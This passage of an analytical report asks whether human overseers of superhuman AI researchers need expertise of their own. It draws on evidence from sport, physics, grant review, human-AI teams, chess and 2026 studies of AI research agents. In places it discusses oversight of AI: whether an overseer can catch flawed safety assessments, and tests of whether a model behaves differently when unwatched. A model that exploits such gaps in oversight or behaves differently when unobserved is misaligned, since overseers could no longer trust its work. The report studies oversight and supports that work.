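In the simplest version of the equation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of payroll improved a club's finish by about 3.7 places. The manager's playing level had no significant effect on average, and neither did managing experience. This counts against the simple idea that better players make better managers, although Dawson and Dobson (2002), using data pooled from several divisions, found that managers who had played internationally were more efficient.

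When Bridgewater and colleagues let the effect of the manager's playing level vary with payroll, they found that having been a top player helped a manager more at a poor club than at a rich one. The table gives their estimates of how payroll's effect on the shortfall under each type of manager differed from its effect under a manager who had played both internationally and in a top league. A negative number means that a higher payroll reduced the shortfall by more under that type of manager.

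| Manager's playing career | Initial estimate | Allowing experience to matter more at richer clubs | Fullest equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top league or international, but not both | −0.31 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Lower leagues only | −1.31* | −0.89* | −0.83 |
| Never professional | −2.41* | −1.66* | −1.59 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The estimates are in a consistent order, with the largest difference for managers who never played professionally. But none is significant in the fullest equation, where the extra terms barely change the estimates but make them less precise. Only about 16 of the 333 observations involve such a manager. The standard errors come from just 20 resamplings of the data, so the significance levels are rough.

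Managing experience had the opposite pattern, with each extra year reducing the shortfall more at rich clubs than at poor ones (estimate −0.100, standard error 0.045). This result held up in the fullest equation, at −0.107, and is the firmer of the two findings.

Taken at face value, the initial estimates also imply that a manager who had never played professionally did better than a former top international at clubs whose payrolls were more than about a fifth above average. Bridgewater and colleagues don't discuss this implication, and the payroll level at which the advantage switches is very uncertain. Still, the expert's advantage in these estimates disappears within the range of ordinary Premier League clubs, whereas in the invented example the expert stays ahead however good the staff become.

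### Teaching and egos

Bridgewater and colleagues attribute the results to two things managers do. A former star can teach players what he knows, and weaker players have more to learn. Their example is Bolton Wanderers, which bought cheap, inexperienced players and relied on its manager, Sam Allardyce, to train them. An experienced manager has learned to handle stars, for instance by persuading a great player to sit on the bench when another club would start him in every match.

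If the effect came from teaching, it should be at least as strong in the lower divisions, where players have even more to learn. But it was not significant in the second and fourth tiers, and in the third it was significant for only one group of managers. Bridgewater and colleagues suggest that weaker Premier League players have more to learn about competing when the stakes are high. That may be right, but they reached this explanation after seeing the results.

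Clubs and managers also choose each other, which might explain the results. Bridgewater and colleagues reasonably reply that only a peculiar kind of matching would produce opposite patterns for playing level and experience. When they compared the same manager's results at different payrolls, their estimates were mostly similar but imprecise.

Former stars may also help poor clubs by recruiting better players. Payroll measures what a club spends, and a manager who judges players well can get better ones for the same money. A famous manager may also attract players who would otherwise go elsewhere, or use old contacts to borrow them from a richer club. Bridgewater and colleagues chose payroll partly so that good recruitment would count in the manager's favour. So some of what looks like the effect of teaching could come from the manager's fame or judgement of players.

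If former stars help by teaching, then the benefit of the overseer's own research ability should shrink as AI systems improve, and eventually vanish, because a superhuman AI researcher has nothing to learn from its overseer about how to do research. It may need to learn what people want from the research, but it isn't obvious that a brilliant researcher would explain that better than anyone else. An eye for talent is more promising, because choosing between research proposals is part of an overseer's job, but it would help only if a human could still recognise the better proposal.

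There is little reason to think that an AI agent minds doing the less glamorous experiments. If experienced managers did better with stars because they could soothe egos, that is no reason to prefer experienced managers for AI. But experience may have helped in some other way, such as better decisions about who should do what. Bridgewater and colleagues also acknowledge that clubs may simply have kept the managers who were already good with stars.

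A football manager in his fifties is a worse player than everybody in his team, however good he once was. The players overtook him because he got older and slower, and he still knows as much about the game as he ever did. His example therefore doesn't show that leaders cope well with staff who have overtaken them in knowledge. Research is mostly thinking, so a system that had overtaken its overseer at research would have overtaken her in most of the mental abilities that a retired footballer keeps.

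### Directors who came from another field

Directors of large physics projects may be better examples of leaders who direct work they have never done. *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* (Collins and Sanders, 2007) discusses interviews with two such directors. They had to make technical decisions about sciences they had never contributed research to, and the scientists who did the research had to accept those decisions. The projects went ahead, although this conflicts with Goodall's standard.

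Sanders knew the problem firsthand. He trained in high-energy physics and then became project manager of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory (Cohen, 1998, *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview*). He arrived with Barry Barish, who told CERN Courier (2020) that the two had worked together on a planned particle detector before Barish joined LIGO in 1994. Barish later shared a Nobel Prize for the project's discovery of gravitational waves.

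Collins and Sanders think such directors rely on interactional and referred expertise. A person with interactional expertise can discuss a field fluently enough to make sound technical judgements without being able to practise it. Referred expertise is expertise from one field applied in another. A director who has built one huge detector has presumably learned how prototypes mislead people and which delays are serious, and much of that should be useful on a different detector.

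Collins, a sociologist, gained interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had with Barish in 2000 about whether LIGO needed more research on noise before building its main instruments. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms was already quiet enough, and that making the arms a hundred times longer would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument that the full-sized version would need. It had not. Barish agreed that adding it could bring new noise, but he thought this would be a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

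Collins had never done the physics, yet by asking about power recycling he found a real gap in an argument by the project's director. An overseer of AI researchers would have to do something similar. If interactional expertise were enough, she would not need to match the AI at research, only to understand the research well enough to ask such questions.

However, Collins had help that she would not have. He drew on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist who knew the prototype and disagreed with Barish. He had also learned the field's language from physicists who could explain their work to a clever outsider. He had spent nearly a decade immersed in the field before he passed as a physicist in a written test, and the test excluded mathematical questions.

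Collins and Evans suspect that interactional expertise decays without regular contact with people who do the work, though they say this needs testing. If AI systems took over alignment research, an overseer would eventually have no human practitioners to talk to and would have to learn about the research from the systems whose work she was judging.

It is also doubtful that somebody with only interactional expertise should have the final say. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) write that in many circumstances such people should not have the power that goes with professional scientists' responsibility. Collins and his colleagues think that specialist skill transfers from one field to another only if the person also has interactional expertise in the new one. A Physics World reviewer of a book by Collins and Evans complains that they generalise from a single, though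 very thorough, case study. The reviewer also thinks most scientists would insist that studying one part of science in detail teaches valuable general lessons. That view would favour an overseer who had done serious research in some field over one who had only learned to talk about it.

The physics directors show that a good leader need not match the best staff in their own specialism, so Goodall's standard is too strict as a requirement. But the directors were physicists leading physicists. They lacked knowledge of a particular field, and nothing suggests that they were less capable scientists than their staff. Given a few years, they could probably have contributed to the field themselves. A human overseer could not catch up with a superhuman AI researcher in a few years, and she would not be better than it at problems in any neighbouring field. We also can't estimate from two successful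 directors how often this kind of leadership fails.

### Will AI really be better at everything?

All this assumes that no human will be an expert relative to the AI. One objection is that AI systems have uneven abilities, so people may remain better at some parts of the work for a long time. In a slide presentation on AI's economic effects, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Similarly, a system might write better research code than any human and still be poor at deciding which experiments to run.

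Suppose again that k is zero in the invented formula, and that the AI has an ability of 11 at writing code but only 4 at interpreting results. The expert, at 5, would catch almost none of the flaws in the code but about 73 per cent of the flaws in the interpretation, compared with about 12 per cent for the generalist, at 2. An alignment expert would then be well worth having, and should spend her time checking the interpretation.

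This is a good reason to want experts while such gaps last. But a system with gaps is not a superhuman AI researcher as this report defines one, so the gaps only postpone the problem. Experts may also be weak in the same places. If AI systems are slow to master tasks with no clear criteria of success, it could be partly because people can't judge those tasks well enough to train them. The expert's own ability on those tasks might be 3 rather than 5. An overseer also has to know where the gaps are, which will be difficult if they change with every new model.

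A broader objection is that it makes no sense to put people and AI systems on a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" that have made it harder for people to reason clearly about advanced AI. They prefer to distinguish capability from power, and they reject the idea that human labour will become unnecessary in a world with "superintelligent" AI.

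Their suspicion of a general quantity called intelligence is a reason not to take the invented formula literally, since the formula gives the leader and the AI one number each. It is a weaker objection to the premise that an AI system is better than the best humans at every research task, because we can compare them task by task without a common scale.

The distinction between capability and power is more useful here. An AI system could be far more capable than its overseer and still have no power to publish a result, start an experiment or deploy a model without her permission. She would not have to be an expert to refuse, and for some purposes this may be enough. For example, she could forbid a dangerous experiment without knowing whether it would have worked. But the plan to automate alignment research also requires her to accept some results, such as an assessment that the next model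 is safe to deploy, and the power to reject a bad assessment won't help her recognise one.

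## Which benefits of a leader's expertise would remain with AI researchers?

Whether expertise would help an overseer recognise which results to accept depends on how expertise helps people who lead humans. Goodall proposes five processes, each stated as propositions for others to test. The table summarises them and adds a guess about superhuman AI researchers.

| Process | What the leader's knowledge does | Does the leader need to match the staff? | Staff trait it works on | With superhuman AI researchers |
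|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Shows which opportunities and problems matter | Probably not | None in particular | Partly remains |
| Standards | Helps the leader judge work and hire well | Goodall thinks so | None in particular, for judging | Contested |
| Credibility | Earns respect, which extends the leader's influence | No, if the leader has a strong record | Respect for achievement | Mostly goes |
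| Working conditions | Shows what specialists need to do good work | Goodall thinks similar ability helps | Morale | Mostly goes |
| Long view | Comes with a love of the work, which makes the leader patient | No | None, since it concerns the leader's own motives | May remain |

### Choosing what to work on

Goodall expects experts to choose strategies that fit the priorities they formed as practitioners. She cites Barker and Mueller (2002), who found that companies spent significantly more on research and development when the chief executive had an advanced science-related degree, while advanced training in business or law made no difference. So chief executives with scientific training are more willing to fund research, but this finding doesn't show whether they fund the right projects.

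Some strategic questions are about what people want. Suppose a company wants an assistant that doesn't mislead its users. Somebody has to decide whether leaving out an awkward fact counts as misleading, and how much helpfulness to give up to avoid misleading people. An AI system might predict people's answers very well, but its prediction is right only if it matches what they want. A human overseer can settle such questions, or ask the people concerned, without being as good at research as the AI.

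Other strategic questions are about what will work, such as whether looking inside a model will reveal deception sooner than testing its behaviour. Answering them requires forecasting research results, which a superhuman AI researcher would by definition do better than the leader.

An alignment expert's advantage is less clear on the questions that remain with people. She would probably notice that a test for false statements misses misleading omissions, and would word the goal to cover them. A generalist might not think of this, though an honest AI could point it out to him. A survey would be more useful than her expertise for finding out how much helpfulness users would give up.

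Experts also favour some disciplines and methods over others. Goodall mentions that the London School of Economics never appoints its director from its own faculty, for fear that the director would favour one discipline. An alignment researcher who has spent ten years on one method may well give it more than its fair share of the computing budget.

### Respect, morale and patience

A leader would lose most of the influence that comes from the staff's respect, because an AI researcher doesn't have to respect its overseer to run the experiment she asks for. A language model might conceivably take more care over a professor's question than a student's, having learned from text in which people do, but an overseer without the expertise could get the same care by typing that she was a professor.

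An expert leader would keep her credibility with other people. Goodall notes that a board may appoint a well-known expert partly to reassure shareholders, customers or donors. An eminent alignment researcher's signature on a safety assessment might similarly reassure a regulator. That is useful if she was able to judge the assessment, but otherwise her reputation makes an unchecked document more convincing.

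An expert who was once one of the staff also knows what conditions they work best in. Goodall thinks these usually include a good deal of autonomy, and studies she cites found that scientists were more creative when they had freedom, encouragement and adequate resources. Encouragement presumably wouldn't help an AI researcher. A system trained on human writing might imitate the resentment of a micromanaged employee, but its developers could try to train that out, which a hospital can't do with its surgeons.

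AI researchers would still need enough data and computing time for their experiments. An expert leader can help by recognizing when a team needs more than it has asked for. But a superhuman AI researcher would know better than she did what its experiments needed, so she would only have to decide whether to believe its request.

A leader's long view is different because it doesn't depend on the staff, so it would remain if AI replaced them. People who spend years becoming experts usually enjoy the work for its own sake, and Goodall expects them to plan further ahead and to tolerate the failures that innovation involves. For example, an expert overseer might delay a launch for another month of tests.

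But the benefit comes from caring about the work, and a generalist could care about safety just as much. A company could also encourage patience in other ways. Barker and Mueller found higher research spending under chief executives who owned shares in the company or had been in the job longer. Enjoying research might even do harm, since the most interesting experiment isn't always the one that would settle whether a model is safe.

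### Setting the standard

Goodall thinks leaders enforce a standard more easily if they have met it themselves. Her example is a top chef who owns a restaurant. The chef may know little about managing waiters but will hire someone as demanding about service as the chef is about food.

No human will have done research as well as a superhuman AI researcher. A demanding overseer may still matter more for an AI system than for human scientists, who bring standards from their training and may keep them under a lax boss. If developers train an AI researcher on the work its overseer accepts, it will learn her standard, so accepting weak evidence would train it to produce more of it.

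On hiring, Goodall cites Baker and Cooper (2005), who found that school principals from more selective universities hired teachers with stronger academic backgrounds. She thinks outstanding people may be better at recognising talent, but she also discusses people's tendency to like those who resemble them, which may explain the principals' choices.

For an overseer, hiring means choosing which model to use, and unlike a school principal, she can give every candidate the same thousand tasks. If the tasks have checkable answers, a generalist can read the scores as well as an expert can. Otherwise, the overseer has to judge the candidates' research, which raises the same problem as judging work.

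### Why creative work may need able evaluators

*Leading Creative People* (Mumford, Scott and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the research on leaders of creative staff and concluded that such leaders need technical and creative problem-solving skills. These skills give them credibility and "provide a basis for structuring an inherently ill-defined task" (quoted in Goodall).

The second reason could well apply to AI. If an overseer asks whether a model is honest, an AI researcher could test whether the model contradicts itself, admits its mistakes, or changes its answers when it seems to think nobody is watching. Somebody then has to decide how much each result reveals about the model's honesty. A person who has worked on similar problems has more experience to draw on in making that decision, even if the AI has more than they do.

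Goodall writes that Mumford and colleagues also reported that only people who share the competencies of creative staff can evaluate them and their ideas. Taken literally, this would rule out human oversight of superhuman research, but it is surely too strong, since referees sometimes find mistakes in papers they could not have written. The review draws on the early studies of scientific teams, which don't show whether the leader's verdicts on particular ideas were right.

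### Grant reviewers who know the field

Li tested reviewers' judgments more directly at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and the NIH funds them roughly in order of score. Li said in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that some scientists suspected the scores had no correlation with later results.

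*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of the study, analysed 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. A simple comparison of applicants with more and fewer related reviewers would have been misleading, because better scientists get more citations from everybody.

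Li avoided this problem by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent committee members, who serve for four years, have more influence than temporary members, partly because each makes the initial assessment of eight to ten applications rather than one or two.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists usually apply for these grants after much of the research is done, and they often publish it even if they don't get the money. Li matched each application to the applicant's articles on the same topic published within a year of the review, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured quality by the number of citations those articles eventually received.

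Each additional related permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1 per cent in relative terms. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, meaning that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area regardless of the quality of the work. This is the kind of disciplinary favouritism that the LSE was worried about.

But related reviewers were also better informed. Li estimates that an extra 100 future citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points if the applicant's one related reviewer was temporary, and by 1.09 points if that reviewer was permanent. (The draft gives these figures per standard deviation of quality, but its other calculations imply that they are per 100 citations.) A reviewer who knew the field could therefore reduce a weak applicant's chance of funding.

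Li then estimated which applications would have won if the committees had treated related applicants like unrelated ones. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations and publications, so the reviewers' knowledge improved the selection slightly more than their favouritism harmed it. The published version, Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes a little more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

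The related reviewers seem to have known something about the projects as well as the applicants' reputations. When Li compared different applications by the same scientist, quality hardly predicted funding unless the scientist was related to a reviewer. This is probably the best evidence here for choosing an alignment expert as overseer.

The gain in judgement was still small in absolute terms. On average, 21 per cent of applications won funding. Even with a related permanent reviewer, an application one standard deviation better than another (302 more citations) was only about 3 percentage points more likely to win. Li's measure of quality is noisy, so the reviewers were probably better than this suggests. But although all the committees consisted of active scientists, in the bottom quarter to third of them better applications were *less* likely to win, perhaps because those committees favoured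 something else, such as new investigators.

I would also expect citations to flatter reviewers from the same field.

Part of a reviewer's advantage may come from predicting what will be popular, since she knows what interests her colleagues and they will write some of the papers that cite the work. Predicting popularity is of little use to an overseer who has to decide whether a safety assessment is correct.

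Li's results also can't show how a generalist manager would have done, because even the unrelated reviewers were biomedical researchers. The reviewers were also judging their peers. If AI systems take over most alignment research, fewer overseers will have recently done research close to the work they are judging.

### Harsher is not the same as more accurate

NIH reviewers know whose work they are judging and may want their own field to get the money. In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a grant competition at a leading research university to see how scores depended on intellectual distance, or how far a proposal lies from the evaluator's own expertise. They assigned proposals to evaluators at random so that evaluators could not choose the ones they liked.

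*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (Gallo et al., 2016) describes a blinded experiment, apparently this one, in which evaluators were harsher on work closer to their own. Li, by contrast, found that reviewers favoured their own area. Hiding the applicants' names may explain some of the difference, because it is harder to help a colleague you can't identify. Reviewers may also have had less reason to promote their field in a single university's competition than at the NIH.

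The harsher evaluators may have seen real flaws that others missed. But someone who knows a field well also has opinions about how to do things, and may mark a proposal down for ignoring them. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to compare the scores with how the projects turned out, as Li did.

An overseer reviewing a safety assessment has some reason to be harsh, because rejecting a sound one wastes time, while accepting a bad one could do far more harm. But any overseer can reject more assessments, so an expert is worth having only if she rejects the right ones. This would be especially difficult with novel work. The best ideas of a superhuman AI researcher might look strange to every human, and an overseer who distrusted whatever she didn't recognise would reject them along with the mistakes.

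Asking several experts may make the verdicts harsher without making them better. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators worked in similar fields had no measurable effect.

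### A total with unknown parts

The leadership studies measure the combined effect of all these processes. In the simplest case:

total benefit = strategy + standards + credibility + working conditions + long view

Goodall estimates the total effect of a leader's expertise but not how much each of the five benefits contributes to it. Even if the estimate were perfect, we couldn't work out from the total alone how much of the effect would remain with AI staff.

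Suppose laboratories led by experts produce ten more good papers a year than laboratories led by generalists. If eight of those papers come from the leader's credibility and from working conditions, a laboratory staffed by AI might keep only two. If eight come from the leader's better judgement of research, it might keep most of the benefit, provided that judgement still works on superhuman research. A leadership study would find a benefit of ten papers in both cases.

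Some of the parts may also be negative. Suppose that an expert's judgement adds 14 papers and her favouritism towards her own field subtracts four, so the net gain is again ten. Her judgement may fail when the research is far beyond her, but she can go on favouring her old field without understanding the new work. She would then be four papers worse than a generalist with no favourites. Li's results make this a realistic concern, because the same reviewers were both better informed and more biased. Li told Kellogg Insight, in *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), that it is often impossible to separate the information people have from their preferences about it.

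The processes may also depend on one another. A proud scientist might ignore good criticism from a leader he doesn't respect, so a leader of human researchers may need credibility for their judgement to have any effect. An AI researcher that revises its work on request doesn't need to respect the leader first, so an expert's judgement could be worth more with AI staff than with human staff, as long as it was still sound.

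The grant studies come closest to isolating the effect of judging, since reviewers don't manage the applicants or maintain their morale. Li's 2 to 3 per cent is a rough estimate of what close knowledge of a field adds to judging, after subtracting the harm done by favouritism. But it can't be converted into a share of the leadership effect, because it comes from comparing scientists closer to a topic with scientists further from it. To estimate what a specialist's judgement adds over a generalist's, researchers would need to have both judge the same anonymous research and check their verdicts against what later work found.

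## Does human expertise still help when the AI is the stronger party?

People already work with AI systems that outperform them at particular tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or playing chess. Researchers can measure how well the person and the system each do alone and how well they do together. This evidence is more relevant to AI oversight than studies of hospitals or football clubs, although most of the tasks are much simpler than research.

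### Adding a person to a better system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well a person and an AI performed together relative to whichever of them did better alone. The difference is expressed as Hedges' g, the gap in average performance divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

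On average, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where the person was better alone, the combination did better than the person (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, as in 249 of the 370 comparisons, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). The people in those experiments still did much better with the AI than without it.

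One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, an expert overseer would become much less valuable once the AI had overtaken her.

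Vaccaro and colleagues also classified participants by whether they were crowdworkers and whether they were experts, and found that the type of participant made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because it compares different experiments, and a study of doctors differs from a study of crowdworkers in much besides the participants' expertise.

### How good the corrections have to be

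When a person reviews an AI's answers and can override them, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

For the hotel reviews this came to −4 percentage points, and for the birds to +17. On yes-or-no questions, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right answer always spoils it. The reviewer therefore breaks even when:

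chance of overriding a wrong answer / chance of overriding a right answer = AI's accuracy / AI's error rate

To avoid lowering accuracy, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one when the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, and at least 99 times as likely when it is right 99 per cent of the time. A hypothetical reviewer who overrides 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones would raise the first AI's accuracy by about nine points and lower the second's by about nine, even though she is equally good at reviewing in both cases.

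This treats all errors as equally bad, which they wouldn't be in alignment research. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very costly errors, even if they lower average accuracy. Suppose that one safety assessment in 100 is wrong, and that accepting a wrong one does 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The overseer should then reject every assessment unless she has a check that sound assessments pass at least about ten times as often as wrong ones. An expert might have such a check when a generalist didn't. But the experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks with known answers, so they can't show whether people are good at catching rare, costly errors.

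### Learning when to trust the AI

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same experiments and argued that their design was partly responsible for the poor results. In a typical study, participants had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

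With feedback, the human–AI combination did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases the combination did clearly worse than the better partner without feedback (g = −0.31) and apparently better with it (g = 0.30, 95 per cent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had coded, and the direction of the results stayed the same.

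So the newer analysis weakens the 2024 result without overturning it, and leaves open what people learned from the feedback. In three studies with data on individual trials, participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. A person who learns to agree with the AI every time no longer makes the results worse, but doesn't improve on what the AI would do alone.

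The importance of feedback is a problem for overseers of alignment research, who may not learn for years whether a safety assessment they accepted was right. If it was badly wrong, they may learn too late. They will probably have plenty of explanations, since an AI researcher can write as many as they ask for, but explanations without feedback were the combination that did worst.

### Chess with engines

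Chess has a longer record of people working with stronger machines. In "centaur" chess, a person consults a chess engine during the game. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online synthesis of research on the game, quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov on a 2005 tournament that allowed such teams. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. People could still improve on an engine's play at that time, but apparently not mainly by being very good at chess.

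A larger study supports this. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional chess, centaur chess and engine tournaments, where an engine plays the whole game for the player. The data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. The abilities that win conventional games became obsolete once players had engines. Some people still did consistently better than others, but the abilities behind their success were unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess ability.

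This comes closest here to a study that varies the overseer's expertise while the machine is stronger, and the expert doesn't do better. One possible reason is that strong players overrule the engine too often, as the invented reviewer did with the more accurate AI. Another is that good results depended on choosing and setting up the engine, which is a different skill from playing. The equivalent for an overseer might be knowing which model to use for a job and how to brief it.

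*AI in Chess* dates the centaur era from 1998 to about 2014 and says that machines alone have dominated since. The end date is necessarily rough, because no single match ended the era. The same synthesis puts the gap between engines and people at 820 points on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected score:

expected score of the weaker player = 1 / (1 + 10^(820/400)) ≈ 0.009

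At that gap, a person would score less than one point in 100 games on average. Engines and people mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable, but a person who tried to improve on the engine's moves would be very unlikely to succeed.

On these dates, human help remained useful for about 15 years after machines overtook the best players. There is no particular reason to expect the same interval in research. Chess teams could quickly learn which ways of working were best, because every game has a result. Chess also has a fixed definition of success, which alignment research lacks.

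### Experts as judges of AI-run research

In mid-2026, AI systems were not yet better than people at every part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

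They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

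Discovering this may not have required an expert. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI tools, and these reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The reviewer built into the agents' own set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. A generalist who knew nothing about personas could have read those reviews and rejected the paper. But one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, so the generalist would have needed a way to decide which reviewer to believe. And since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

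The human experts were better at ranking the faults. The AI reviews listed fatal problems, such as conclusions drawn from a few hand-picked examples, alongside many trivial ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and added caveats when they should have started again. The experts' ability to rank faults looks like what Mumford and colleagues expected a technically skilled leader to contribute to ill-defined problems.

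But the experts gave that judgement only at the end. During the runs, people fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research. An expert who had checked the work on the second day might have told an agent to test its first idea properly. The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors' own, so this advice could have rescued the project, but the study didn't test this. The study also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's answers to questions they had already answered in their own way.

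Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy to predict what would happen. Of the eleven who answered the relevant question, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did not. The collaborators' professional knowledge was a poor guide to which parts of the agents' work most needed checking.

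### Experts as a source of direction

People did less well against the AI on alignment problems that have benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that Anthropic built with Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, measures the improvement on several benchmarks, and tries again.

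Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the researchers had one attempt while the agents could revise their methods after every score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

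A second experiment is more relevant to overseers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with one of the human ideas and 30 without. In the guided runs, the agents had to carry out the idea faithfully before changing it, and could abandon it only after giving it a fair try. The two sets reached similar scores. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help either.

On this task, agents given an expert's suggestion did about as well as agents given none, so a generalist who just told them to start would have done equally well. Human knowledge may still have helped, because all the agents began by reading a survey of published research, most of which people presumably wrote. The experiment tested only a suggestion made at the start, not whether an expert could have improved a run by watching it and intervening.

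People also decided how to measure success. Chen and colleagues chose the ten behaviours, selected the benchmarks and disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's other abilities. The choice of benchmarks mattered because agents that trained against only one found methods that didn't work more widely. Expert knowledge may therefore help more in designing the test than in suggesting how to pass it. The study can't confirm this, because nobody asked a generalist to choose a different set of benchmarks for comparison.

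Chen and colleagues also had a weaker AI work on a slightly stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet had found training data that brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet could do this because the audit scored each attempt, so it never had to rely on its own judgement of whether the training had worked. However, the two models were very close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities. The method also depends on having a score to improve, which would not exist for a danger that nobody has yet learned to measure.

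### How often people step in

Everyday use falls somewhere between these cases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined the tasks the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

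That figure suggests that people were still useful, but it doesn't show how much. It includes only tasks with a clear outcome, as judged by an AI classifier. An intervention might have saved a task from failure, or the researcher might have used it to add something they forgot to mention at the start. Because the figure covers only successes, it can't show whether the agents would have failed without help. It also doesn't show whether expertise mattered, since OpenAI did not compare interventions by stronger and weaker researchers.

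In some areas the need for human experts was already falling. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance declined during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. It is usually easy to see whether a repair has worked. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This might be because people are better at choosing priorities, or because OpenAI has not asked agents to do much planning.

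### An experiment that varies the overseer

None of the 2026 studies put experts and non-experts in charge of the same AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which non-experts would work with agents on research problems that other people had solved too recently for the agents to have learned the answers in training. The experimenters would vary the team's structure and review methods, and measure how often each arrangement reproduced the correct result.

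As written, the proposal varies how people work with the agents and leaves their expertise alone. Adding a group of experts would provide the missing comparison:

value of expertise = success rate with expert overseers − success rate with non-expert overseers

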